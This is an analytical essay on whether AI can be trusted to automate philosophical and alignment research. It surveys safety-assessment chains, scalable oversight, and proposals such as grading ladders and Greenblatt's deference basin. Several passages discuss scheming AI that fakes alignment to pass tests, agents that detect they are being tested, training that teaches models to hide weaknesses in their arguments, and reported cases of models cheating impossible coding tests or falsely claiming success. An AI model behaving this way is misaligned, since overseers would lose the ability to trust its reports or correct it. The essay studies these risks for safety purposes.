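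Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating the alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, and he would use a huge amount of that research to make it safe to automate the conceptual part. On his plan, people don't have to finish the foundations before AI begins. They still have to decide which checkable results would justify trusting AI with conceptual work, and that decision is partly conceptual. Africa allows that a better way of checking, such as a tool that quickly derives testable predictions from a proposed definition, could overturn his own forecast. He also mentions that AI may turn out to be able to match good research taste by searching through many options.

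The researcher can partly test her own case. After a few months she could describe her problem to the best available AI system, leave out her answer, and see whether the system reaches the same definition or a better one. If it does, she can move on, and if it doesn't, she could try again with each new model. The test is harder to interpret if the system gives a different answer and defends it well, because she would have to judge between that answer and her own.

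## The case for using AI on conceptual questions now

A researcher who compares her own definition of a claimant with an AI system's is already using AI for conceptual research. Some people want much more of this, and soon. Vaintrob and her co-authors advised strategists to leave later questions for later, but made an exception for work that helps AI assistance arrive sooner or work better. These advocates want to do that work. They expect AI to make philosophy and strategy much easier eventually, but worry that this will happen shortly after people needed the answers.

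### What a few months could change

Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* ranks "automated macrostrategy" second in a list ordered roughly by enthusiasm. Macrostrategy is research on the largest questions about humanity's future, such as how to design institutions that include digital beings. The article argues that a deliberate effort could get AI to do this work about three to six months earlier, and that even this gain could matter a great deal.

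Getting AI help six months earlier could determine whether a question meets the condition for postponing it, a + d ≤ u. Suppose officials have to decide in five years (u) what legal rights AI systems should have. If AI help arrives in 5.2 years (a) and the research then takes 0.1 years (d), the answer comes about four months late. If the help arrives six months earlier, the answer comes after 4.8 years, in time for the decision.

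Getting AI help six months earlier would make no difference to most questions. If their deadlines fell evenly over the next 15 years, the earlier help would come in time for only one more question in 30. The case for hurrying is therefore strongest if important decisions cluster around the time AI becomes capable. They might if AI produces a century of progress in a decade, because six months would then bring as much change as five years normally do.

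Advocates also doubt that AI companies will build this ability quickly without encouragement. A company can train a model to write code by running the code to check it, but nobody can look up the right answer to a strategic question. Forethought adds that the people who grade models' answers may judge philosophy poorly, and that models have few examples of great strategic thinking to learn from. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, found that models judged philosophical critiques hardly any better when they reasoned at length first. Their best guess is that companies train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. They tested models from 2025 and earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

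Ozzie Gooen, who builds software for forecasting and decision analysis, thinks people exaggerate the difference between AI's progress on work that is easy to check and its progress on work that is not. He points out that AI has also improved at the parts of programming that are hard to verify. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt expects companies to solve a reasonable fraction of the problem of training AI for hard-to-check work, because customers will pay for some of it. But he sees little quick commercial reward for good judgement on questions where feedback is poor, and companies may find it easier to train on checkable tasks and hope the skills transfer.

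### Tools, tests and money

One of the favourite proposals in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) was an organisation that would start using AI to investigate important questions. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, from the same year, recommended that developers measure AI's ability to reach true beliefs and improve it ahead of other abilities.

In its newer, more specific list, Forethought calls for a plan to increase macrostrategy output a hundredfold. People would build scaffolds, which are programs that guide a model through a long task, and models that rate arguments. They would design something better than journals and peer review, so that AI researchers could build on one another's work. They would also train human managers to get the most from each new model. The organisers would need early access to the best models, agreements to rent computing power, and well over $100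 million to run the models. They would also ask decision-makers to commit, at least informally, to considering the results.

Gooen once imagined paying $10 to $100 for an AI essay as good as a leading blogger's. At that price, $100 million would buy 1 million to 10 million essays. Since nobody could read them all, much of the money would probably go to systems that check, compare and discard other systems' work. Those systems would have to identify good arguments, which is why test sets matter so much to the programme.

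Cooper and colleagues collected short statements of positions, along with critiques of each. They did not ask raters whether the positions were true, because they reasoned that people who disagree about a philosophical conclusion can often agree about whether a particular argument is good, especially if they can see what it is responding to.

One argument in the collection tries to get a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is mistaken because the premise is only about what she believes. A better critique is that the second premise makes a moral claim, since it implies that her moral beliefs are true. Three raters gave the bad critique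 overall scores between 0 and 0.05, and the good one between 0.95 and 1. They could agree on this without settling whether anyone can ever derive an "ought" from an "is".

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities besides the overall one. These include how central its target is to the position, how much damage it does, and whether its claims are correct. The researchers then test a model by asking it to rate the same critiques. One of their measures looks at every pair of critiques of the same position:

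loss = (sum of the human score gaps for pairs the model puts in the wrong order) / (number of pairs)

Suppose the human rater scores three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. If the model reverses only the last two, its loss is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. If it reverses only the first two, its loss is 0.4/3, or about 0.13, because it ranks a mediocre critique above a very good one.

The first version had 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings by six people. Emery Cooper supplied 946 of the ratings, so a model that does well largely agrees with one careful person. Cooper and colleagues warn that a model might also get far by recognising style, because critiques written by models are mostly weak, while the researchers' own long ones are almost always strong. A later version lists 763 human-written critiques, which should make that shortcut harder. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used this version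 to test how a new kind of training affected models' judgement. The original prompt was not public, so the researchers had to write their own, and their models' results can be compared with one another but not with the published results.

A test set can be small, but Forethought thinks useful training would probably need dozens of times more human evaluations than this. A rating takes 5 to 15 minutes on average when the texts are short. At ten minutes each, 36 times as many ratings would take about 8,700 hours, or just under five years of one person's work. That would cost little compared with a budget of $100 million, so the main constraint is finding people whose judgement is worth copying. Forethought suggests asking graduate students in philosophy, and designing tests that distinguish good reasoning from flattery or from avoiding taboo conclusions.

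Greenblatt would also train AI on checkable tasks that call for similar skills, such as forecasting or playing games where it is unclear which model of the situation is right. Developers could measure which of these tasks improve conceptual work and train on them more. Measuring that would still require a trustworthy test of conceptual work, so better training data can't replace test sets.

### Letting later AI grade today's advice

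Gooen calls a system that could do high-level strategic analysis an "AI intellectual". He thinks one is within reach, because the commentators his community trusts most rely mainly on public information and careful analysis. He expects the early systems to be mediocre but useful, and people to trust them gradually, as they did driver-assistance systems in cars. Even if AI were to transform the world in five years, he thinks it might take three of those years for AI intellectuals to become good enough and for institutions to trust them.

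He suggests judging their advice with an AI that does not exist yet. A person or a present-day system recommends a strategy, and everyone agrees that in ten years the most trusted AI evaluator will score it. Forecasting systems then predict that score today. If the predicted score is 7 out of 10 for one plan for managing access to orbit and 4 for another, officials have a reason to prefer the first plan long before the evaluator exists.

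The method turns an uncheckable question into a forecast of a later AI's verdict, and people can eventually check that forecast. The verdict may be wrong, though. If the later AI has a mistaken view of fairness, the best forecaster will be the one that predicts the mistake. Ten years is also a long time to wait to learn which forecasters are good. People could instead ask next year's models to grade this year's advice, which would provide a track record sooner but from a less able judge. Gooen allows for waiting until a sufficiently trustworthy evaluator exists.

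Gooen doesn't expect even excellent systems to change much quickly. He says good forecasting methods are still a niche interest and organisations often ignore them. One reader fears instead that strategic skill might be the last thing an AI needs before it can take over the world. Gooen thinks this is too simple, and guesses that a company with a 10 per cent better strategist might become 5 per cent more effective each year. He would start with systems about twice as good as the best human intellectuals and use their advice to decide whether to build stronger ones.

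### What automating philosophy would require

Cooper and colleagues' test set measures how well a model judges criticism of an existing argument. If Ruthenis is right that the core of philosophy is making new ontologies, a model could score perfectly and still be unable to make them. In his essay for the AI Impacts competition, he says a good ontology should need far fewer concepts than a full description of its subject, predict that subject fairly accurately, and work for all or nearly all cases.

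He borrows a formal version from John Wentworth. Let L be a set of detailed facts, L₁, L₂ and so on, and let H be a short summary of them. H is a good summary if

P(Lᵢ | H, all the other facts in L) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H)

Once someone knows H, the other details tell her almost nothing more about Lᵢ. For example, the Lᵢ could be small pieces of a spinning gear, and H the gear's speed and material. Examining one piece tells her a lot about the others if she doesn't know H, but only about minor defects if she does, so knowing H lets her study each piece separately. Similarly, a good ontology lets chemists work without studying psychology.

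In this scheme, most expert reasoning starts with an H that somebody else has already found. An engineer who turns a reactor's specification into instructions moves from H to L, and an analyst who works out how a local election will affect the world economy moves from L to H. Ruthenis thinks philosophers have the harder task of finding H from L alone. He suspects they search semi-randomly through many candidates, using rules of thumb that nobody has managed to describe.

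He argues that language models have absorbed many ready-made summaries from people but cannot find new ones. On his view, an AI that could automate philosophy would be generally intelligent, and any generally intelligent AI would become good at philosophy, because finding new ontologies makes all other thinking easier. If he is right, nobody can build a competent AI philosopher long before building AI that can do nearly everything else. This is a serious objection to the programme, which tries to develop AI's conceptual skill sooner. He also thinks people can't hand philosophical tasks to AI efficiently until they know how to divide the work and recognise success, so he puts most of his hope in research like Wentworth's.

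Ruthenis's 2024 claim that language models can't contribute to philosophy on their own was about the models of that time. His definition also makes the claim hard to test, because if a model proposed a useful new concept, a sceptic could say that it had only recombined old ones. But Forethought's programme doesn't need AI to find new ontologies straight away, since much strategic research uses familiar concepts.

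Another competition entry deals with this more ordinary work. It describes wisdom as largely the product of long experience, which people store in habits, traditions and written records, and which models absorb from their training data. Little of that experience applies to strategy about advanced AI, because history offers few good parallels. The alternative is to model how people and institutions behave and work out the consequences. According to the essay, AI should help here by making scenario exercises cheaper, since even the models of 2024 could play the part of a government or company reasonably well. The essay argues that AI is less likely to help find new moral principles, because Jeremy Bentham and Immanuel Kant could test each idea against their own moral feelings, and an AI may have no equivalent.

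### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic, and gives about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. The estimate covers only whether such AI is possible, not when it might be built or whether any particular plan would succeed. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks that even AI that fell short would probably do better than people.

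The main support for this is that people already know some things they can't check. For example, we know that stars still exist after they pass beyond the observable universe. Our ability to reason about such things was a byproduct of the intelligence that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. AI developers can aim at philosophical skill directly, so they might do better than evolution did. A critic could reply that some insights depend on consciousness, and that a system that has never felt pain can't see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog answers that models already pick up many human intuitions from human writing, and that people could build conscious AI if they had to.

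Superintelligent AI might also be good at philosophy without special effort, but Bentham's Bulldog is unsure whether it will be. The guest post therefore describes two ways to make AI more likely to be good at it.

The escalating ladder depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. A reader can tell that Derek Parfit was an outstanding moral philosopher without being able to write as he did. Under this plan, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and developers train the systems to improve. Once the systems are somewhat better than the philosophers, they grade the next generation, which grades the one after it. Graders should reward skill rather than agreement with their own views, although a wild enough conclusion may show that something went wrong.

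If each generation is 20 per cent better than its graders, then after five rounds the systems are about 2.5 times (1.2⁵) as good as the people who started the process. But the graders' standards may also drift. If each generation passes on 95 per cent of the standard it received and replaces the rest with its own quirks, about 77 per cent (0.95⁵) of the original standard remains after five rounds.

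| Rounds | Ability, gaining 20% a round | Original standard left at 95% fidelity | Original standard left at 99% fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 times | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 6.2 times | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 38 times | 36% | 82% |

These numbers are only illustrative, since philosophical ability has no unit, but a long series of generations does need very accurate grading. After 20 rounds at 95 per cent, the systems would be extremely good at meeting a standard that was mostly quirks. People would also find it hard to correct them. If people can recognise work at most 20 per cent better than their own, they can grade the first generation above them but not the second, which is 44 per cent better.

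Bentham's Bulldog names two ways the ladder could fail. First, the ability to recognise good philosophy might stop exceeding the ability to do it. If the gain fell by half each round, from 20 per cent to 10 to 5, the systems would never get past about 1.46 times the starting level. Bentham's Bulldog would find it a bit surprising if recognition abruptly lost its lead, since the same pattern seems to hold in other fields. Second, greater skill might not lead to truth. An ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree, in which case better graders would only produce better defences of both views.

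As a safeguard, developers could run several ladders with different models and trust only the conclusions that all of them reach. But this helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and models trained on much the same human writing may share a systematic error.

### Shulman's plan

The ladder requires someone to judge philosophy at every step. Carl Shulman, who works on the long-run effects of AI, has a plan that avoids this, and Bentham's Bulldog calls it arguably the most promising. Developers would train superintelligent systems, each with its own "epistemic constitution", or set of rules for reasoning. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data less closely. The systems would then answer checkable questions in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. People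 would keep the systems that did best and ask them the questions nobody can check.

The plan works only to the extent that skill at checkable questions correlates with skill at uncheckable ones, such as those in philosophy. If both kinds of skill follow bell curves and their correlation is ρ, a system that is *m* standard deviations above average on checkable questions should, on average, be ρ × *m* above average on uncheckable ones. The best of ten systems will typically have an *m* of about 1.5, and the best of 100 about 2.5. With a ρ of 0.5, choosing from 100 systems instead of ten raises the expected advantage in philosophy from about 0.8 to 1.25 standard deviations. With a ρ of 0.1, the expected advantage is only 0.25 even for the best of 100. Learning the value of ρ would therefore be more useful than training extra systems, but measuring it would require knowing which philosophical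 answers were right.

Bentham's Bulldog describes the weak point similarly. Good reasoning about checkable matters may mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data, while good moral reasoning may depend on starting with the right intuitions. If so, two systems could forecast equally well and still disagree about whether a copied mind deserves its own share of space, because their answers to that question would not affect their forecasting scores. The post offers some hope that superintelligent systems would at least avoid common human biases, such as caring too little about the scale of very large problems. It also suggests combining the views of several of the best systems to reduce the influence of any one system's peculiarities.

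Someone could use both plans and trust the answers on which they agree. Because the methods are so different, their agreement would be better evidence than agreement between several ladders. A research group could also try a small version of Shulman's plan now. It would give current models different instructions about how to reason, score them on forecasts, and check whether the best forecasters also do best on Cooper and colleagues' critiques. That would give a rough estimate of ρ for judging arguments, though not for reaching true conclusions.

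### AI that makes itself more trustworthy

Greenblatt considers what people should do if they have to defer to AI in a hurry. Deferring means letting AI do virtually all the work of building its successors, managing the dangers of advanced AI and making strategic decisions. That work includes conceptual research that people can't check. He thinks buying more time would be much better but expects that developers may not get it.

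He hopes the first systems won't need to be perfect. If they are trustworthy, wise and competent enough, they will work on making the next generation more so. He calls this range of starting points the "Basin of Good Deference", since a ball released anywhere in a basin rolls towards the bottom. In the ladder example, errors built up because each generation lost part of the standard. Systems in the basin would look for and repair such errors.

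Suppose we could score trustworthiness from 0 to 1, and that the edge of the basin were at 0.6. Let each generation's score *q* determine the next one's by the rule

next *q* = *q* + 0.5 × (*q* − 0.6)

If the first systems score 0.7, the next three generations score 0.75, 0.83 and 0.94, but if they start at 0.5, the scores fall to 0.45, 0.38 and 0.26. A fairly small difference at the start decides whether later scores rise or fall, and in reality nobody knows where the threshold is or how to measure the score.

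Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works and how easily developers could get into it. He suggests aiming for systems that match the best human experts in safety research and judgement. To the objection that those experts disagree, he replies that any of several thoughtful researchers with very different views would probably be good enough, though poor choices might make the work several times slower.

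If developers get a good start, he tentatively puts the AI systems' chance of managing the dangers, with perhaps a month's lead over less careful competitors, at ">90%?". If the odds of a good start were even, and developers always failed without one, the overall chance of success would be only about 45 per cent. For most of the essay he also sets aside scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. A scheming system could pass any test of its philosophical judgement by telling people what they wanted to hear.

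Even if an AI isn't scheming, it is hard to test. People can run it on a conceptual project for a few months but may need years to judge the result. Training on human verdicts could also produce a system that imitates human mistakes. Greenblatt suggests comparing an AI's work with unpublished conceptual research by human groups, which the AI can't have learned from its training data. Developers could also train several systems with better and worse human supervision, then give them tasks that are harder to check than anything in their training. If the poorly supervised systems did almost as well as the others, their good behaviour would probably not depend on people catching every mistake. Greenblatt expects this testing to be a mess if developers have only a few months for it.

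Until the tests are good enough, he would let AI take over some tasks while people keep others. For example, people could keep choosing the overall strategy if that was the only thing AI did badly. Even after a full handover, he wants people to control long-run decisions about values, such as how to use resources beyond Earth. AI systems could supply most of the research on how to divide distant galaxies, but people would still have to decide whether to accept it.

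## The case that automated conceptual research will mislead

People who have to accept or reject an AI system's research can badly misjudge it even if the system never tries to deceive them. The system may make mistakes that people are bad at noticing, and training it on their approval can remove the other mistakes but leave these. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes this case in the most detail. The paper is about alignment research, but most of its reasons apply to any research that people judge mainly by argument.

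### What an overall safety assessment needs

They criticise a plan in which developers start with AI agents that can do empirical alignment work, such as writing code and running experiments, and confirm that these agents are not scheming. The agents help show that the next generation is safe, that generation does the same for its successor, and people hand over more of the research each time. Once the agents outperform people at every relevant task, they take main responsibility for the research.

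Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that the next agent is not scheming. It may be a formal safety case, a risk report or one expert's judgement. Developers want the assessment to show a low risk, but it also has to be calibrated. Among agents assessed as having a 1 per cent chance of scheming, about one in a hundred should be scheming. If the next agent will also do alignment research, the assessment has to cover whether people will be able to judge that agent's work well enough to assess the agent after it.

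Bowkis and colleagues worry that this research will produce a convincing but wrong assessment, leading developers to deploy a dangerous agent in good faith. They are less worried that it will fail to find any way of aligning the next agent, because people would then know it had failed and could stop. They set aside the danger that a scheming agent could sabotage the research.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, calls a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, as proving a theorem does, and fuzzy if it doesn't. People can judge some fuzzy tasks very well, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, though they would struggle to write down the rule they use. On fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, human judgement is systematically flawed, so a second or third opinion may repeat the mistake.

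A safety assessment depends on several tasks of this kind. Researchers can't put a powerful agent in a position to do serious harm to see what happens, so they have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the model, or weaker models deliberately made to misbehave. They then have to judge what the results imply about a different system in a different situation. They also have to combine many uncertain results into one probability, decide which lines of research deserve more work, and judge whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

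Even work that looks well defined contains such judgements. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour must choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might provoke them, interpret what the model did and decide what to report. In the early stages of automation, people make most of the large judgements. Later, the agents invent the concepts and measurements themselves, and people become more like a funding body that reads reports on research it has paid for.

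### Why reviewers miss the errors

Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, although they had little evidence for it. The Michelson-Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues conclude from such cases that experts often judge badly, and that science has progressed anyway because later work exposes their mistakes. Later work does this less reliably in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test with confidence. With powerful AI, the correction may come too late, because people might discover that a safety assessment was wrong only when the disaster it should have prevented happens.

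Human researchers make undetected errors too, so the case against automation depends on AI's errors being harder to find. The main reason to expect this is how developers train AI. Suppose a system makes 100 serious errors in a year's papers, and reviewers catch 90. Developers train it on the reviewers' verdicts until it no longer makes those 90. The system now makes a tenth as many errors, but reviewers catch none of the ten that remain. They may then conclude that it has stopped making errors and give it harder work. Training on approval can also teach a system to hide the weaknesses in its arguments, because hiding a weakness can win approval just as repairing it can.

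AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", from which the model could learn that it is being tested. A reviewer might notice the file name. But models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could also recognise a test from clues that no reviewer would think to check. Later systems may rely on concepts so unfamiliar that people can't follow their arguments. Agents can also write papers much faster than people can read them, and reviewers miss more mistakes when they hurry.

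An error can spread once agents design their own measures of success. If an agent proposes a flawed measure of honesty, every later project that tries to improve the score inherits the flaw.

Bowkis and colleagues support their claim that current models make errors of this general sort with company reports from April 2026 on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Models therefore sometimes cover up a failure, but these figures do not measure whether people notice, because anyone who sets an impossible task knows that a report of success is false. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are easy to catch at present. Their prediction about errors that are harder to catch is difficult to support with examples, since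 anyone who can give an example has already detected the error. Better evidence would come from comparing how often AI-written and human-written papers turn out to be wrong after passing the same careful review.

### Errors that checks share

Checking work several times catches more flaws only if the reviewers miss different ones. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of serious flaws. If their misses are independent, the probability that a serious flaw gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If they all miss the same flaws, it is still 10 per cent.

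Most real cases lie in between. In the table, each reviewer still misses 10 per cent of all flaws, but all three always miss certain flaws, and their other misses are independent.

| Flaws that no reviewer can see | Flaws that get past all three |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1% |
| 5 in 100 | 5% |
| 10 in 100 | 10% |

If the reviewers share a blind spot that covers one flaw in 100, the three reviews together miss about 11 times as many flaws as they seem to. Adding more reviewers hardly helps. A fourth would cut the figure in the top row to 0.01 per cent but leave the one below it at about 1 per cent.

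AI reviewers are likely to share blind spots, because copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers it learned in training), and different models often learn from largely the same data. People also share biases, and whole fields share assumptions.

Shared assumptions can also turn correct results into a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how language models behave. Suppose the odds of scheming start out even, and each result is twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming. If the ten results are treated as independent, they multiply the odds that the agent is safe by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers are no evidence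 and the chance of scheming is still 50 per cent. The overall chance of scheming is then 0.9 × 0.1 per cent plus 0.1 × 50 per cent, or about 5 per cent. This is roughly 50 times as high, even though every result was reported accurately and every paper was open about relying on the theory.

Someone who knows about the shared theory can allow for it in this way. Dependencies that nobody has noticed are harder to handle, and comparing papers two at a time won't always reveal them. If you toss two coins and write down whether they match, knowing one of the three facts doesn't help you guess either of the others, but knowing two lets you work out the third. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new agent gains an ability that fifty papers all assumed it would lack, all fifty fail at the same time.

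Developers could avoid some of this by basing the assessment on a few key papers. If an agent chooses the papers, though, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues think methods from forecasting and safety engineering may help, including diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on which others. These diagrams can show only the dependencies somebody has thought of.

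### Reported flaws and clean verdicts

People who can't find the errors themselves might ask another AI system to look for them. One reader of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research objected that a person can usually check an AI's claim that a paper lacks a specific important idea, but can't confirm that nothing is missing when the AI says the paper looks good. The reader had asked language models about theories that rested on a confusion, and the models had responded politely without mentioning it.

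Suppose the researcher who works on space governance has 300 papers, and 100 of them contain a serious flaw. An AI reviewer finds the flaw in 60 of those and raises no false alarms. She can check the 60 reports and throw those papers out. The other 240 get a clean verdict, but 40 of them, or about 17 per cent, are flawed. If the reviewer finds only 20 of the flaws, 80 of the 280 papers with a clean verdict are flawed, or about 29 per cent. The review helps in both cases, but she can't tell from the verdicts how many flaws the reviewer missed.

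A commenter in a related discussion compared philosophy with chess, where confirming that a move is best is no easier than finding it, because both require looking at every reply. Similarly, showing that an argument is sound would require showing that every possible objection fails. Mathematicians can avoid this work because a correct proof rules out all counterexamples at once.

Other readers suggested asking less of an AI reviewer, either that it mention every problem it is aware of or that it miss no more than a good human reviewer would. Carlsmith answered that other fields have the same difficulty. An AI company that asks for a better model design can test whatever the AI proposes, but it can't verify that the AI overlooked nothing better. This reply works when people are looking for improvements, because an overlooked design is only a missed opportunity. It is much less reassuring about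 a safety assessment, where the overlooked consideration may be the one that shows the agent is dangerous.

People can estimate how much an AI reviewer misses by testing it on known flaws. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who overlook them, and seeing whether AI help improves their judgement. Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a set of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. But these tests measure how often reviewers miss errors that somebody knew how to make, and the rate for errors nobody has thought of could be much higher.

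Dai made a similar point in the discussion of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*. A reader had proposed building successively better models of philosophical reasoning and relying on them once they kept agreeing with one another and with careful human reasoners. Dai replied that all the models could fail on whole classes of philosophical problems, and that nobody would test for this because nobody had yet realised those problems existed.

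### Judging the process behind the work

Carlsmith points out that people rarely judge work only by reading it. Someone who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still ask who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it. He calls reading the book "output-focused" evaluation and asking about its authors "process-focused", and says most real judgements mix the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob doesn't seem capable of inventing it. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

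Evaluating the process is a good alternative to requiring that people be able to verify every piece of AI research themselves. With enough evidence about how a system works and how it has behaved, its clean verdict could deserve trust, as a good doctor's does. Developers could look inside the model for signs of deception and study how its behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. If people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a system on level 1 and see how it does on level 2. Good results would give them some reason to trust it on level 3.

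The reply depends on the step people can't check resembling the one they can. That is plausible for harder physics problems but more doubtful for the step from forecasts to theories of fairness, because a system that has learned to satisfy a reliable check may behave differently when there isn't one. Bowkis and colleagues give an intermediate example. Developers want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, so they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks seem similar, and an agent that predicts well may have learned a lot about what drives models' behaviour. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent has only learned to predict the results of bad tests. To find out whether its skill carried over, the developers would have to judge the experiments it designs, which they couldn't do in the first place.

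Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to avoid this problem. Researchers could develop a theory of how training generalises, good enough to predict the result without checking it. Or they could get better at judging the hard task itself, through scalable oversight.

Most oversight methods divide a hard question into easier ones for people to answer, then combine the answers. But some of the smaller questions are still matters of judgement, such as how much we can learn about a different agent from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model. Bowkis and colleagues think the division is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, and say nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. They are more critical of how existing methods combine the answers. In a debate about a deductive argument, a judge can reject the conclusion after finding one bad step, but a safety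 assessment combines many probabilities that depend on one another, and it can be wrong even if a judge gets each of them right.

Carlsmith also doubts that oversight can extend judgement without limit. He finds it hard to believe that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with AI systems debating it for them. But his immediate goal is AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, who have a reasonable chance of judging work at their own level. The worry about arguments that nobody can follow therefore applies mainly to later, stronger systems. Experts are less likely to catch errors that they share. As Carlsmith notes, alignment experts also disagree about whose research is good, so developers would have to decide which experts to match.

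### Starting with empirical research

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research before conceptual research. His plan assumes that people can judge AI's experiments about as well as they judge research in biology or physics. If so, they could have AI run an enormous number of experiments on how to judge conceptual work.

He suggests, for example, that developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities, working with the AI, can reproduce them. They could train a forecasting system on data up to a certain date and score its predictions of later events. They could also build a simulated society, have AI systems predict the effects of different policies on it, and run the simulation to check the predictions. Philosophy has fewer known answers, but tests could use people's verdicts on particular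 arguments, as Cooper and colleagues' test set does.

Carlsmith argues that people can build AI that does good conceptual research without first doing a great deal of it themselves, just as they could build an AI physicist without doing much physics. He is right that the plan is therefore not circular, but it also needs somebody to decide that the first automated researchers are safe to use. Carlsmith acknowledges that this decision is partly conceptual, since someone has to turn many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can make it without much AI help. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that they can do so reliably, because combining evidence is one of the tasks on which they think human judgement is systematically flawed.

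The plan still improves on automating everything at once, because people have to rely on less unchecked conceptual work at the start. How well it works depends on whether the empirical results are as easy to judge as Carlsmith expects. If small choices about what to test and how to interpret the results are as common as Bowkis and colleagues say, agents could introduce hidden errors into the research that people later use to decide how far to trust AI with philosophy.

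Like Greenblatt, Carlsmith expects commercial demand to drive some progress on hard-to-check work, but he gives two reasons this may not be enough. A company can try again if flawed AI research ruins a training run, but it may not get a second chance after a flawed safety case. Companies may also learn to automate fields such as biology only once their systems are much more powerful, which would be too late to help with the safety of earlier systems.

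Bowkis and colleagues do not conclude that people should abandon automated alignment research. Most of the experiments they recommend need a fuzzy task with a known answer. One source of such tasks is work that an expert can judge but a novice can't, which lets researchers measure how much an oversight method helps the novice. Another is research that people finished after an AI system's training cutoff. Researchers could give an agent the notes and code from partway through such a project and compare its next steps with what people did. They could also test whether agents can forecast groups of related events, since that requires accounting for how the events depend on one another.

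Their most unusual proposal is to compress a large body of research. An agent would produce a few new pieces of research that capture what thousands of papers found. A separate agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new pieces alone, and more accurate predictions would mean a higher score. People could then study the new pieces closely and would have far fewer dependencies to keep track of. But a high score would not show that the conclusions were true, because if all the papers share a mistake, the best summary of them will contain it too.

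The tests with experts and novices can show that a method brings a novice's judgement closer to an expert's, but not that the expert is right. Tests on finished research avoid this problem only where later evidence has settled the question, which happens often in empirical work but seldom in philosophy.

### Handing over a method nobody understands

Dai thinks philosophy is harder to hand over to AI than other research because people don't know what they are doing when they do philosophy. His "argument from philosophical difficulty" builds on his worry that wrong philosophical ideas could lead a powerful AI to waste most of the future. People have worked on some philosophical questions for hundreds or thousands of years without settling them. Advanced AI may soon force decisions that depend on the answers, such as how an AI should bargain with its rivals, whether it should modify itself and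 what people owe to other AI systems. If AI speeds up technology but not philosophy, these decisions will come before the answers.

Having AI speed up philosophy as well would help, but people have found no method for philosophy comparable to those of science. They used philosophy to work out how to study nature, and the resulting methods were much faster than philosophy itself. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that can change its answer any number of times. The computer solves a problem if it eventually settles on the right answer, but someone watching can't tell whether the current answer is final. Similarly, an AI's theory of fairness could withstand a thousand objections and still be refuted by the next one.

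AI might instead learn philosophy by imitating philosophers. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai divides their reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and changing how they do both in light of past arguments. He thinks machines may be able to learn to evaluate arguments fairly well. Developers could then search for the arguments that score highest, and Dai allows that this could work. But an AI would have few examples of philosophers proposing important new ideas, and it couldn't observe the changes in how they think. A philosopher who reads about copied minds may come to distrust her own intuitions about how to count people. Her next paper will contain a new conclusion but perhaps no trace of what changed her mind, so an AI that learned from her papers could reach the same conclusion without acquiring the distrust.

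This is weak as an argument that AI can't learn philosophy. Language models learned to write good prose although nobody could have stated the rules, and their training data includes philosophers' letters, replies and retractions as well as finished papers. Dai's other point is stronger. If nobody understands how philosophers reason, nobody can be sure that a good imitation will still reason well about questions philosophers haven't reached, which are the ones people would most want to ask it.

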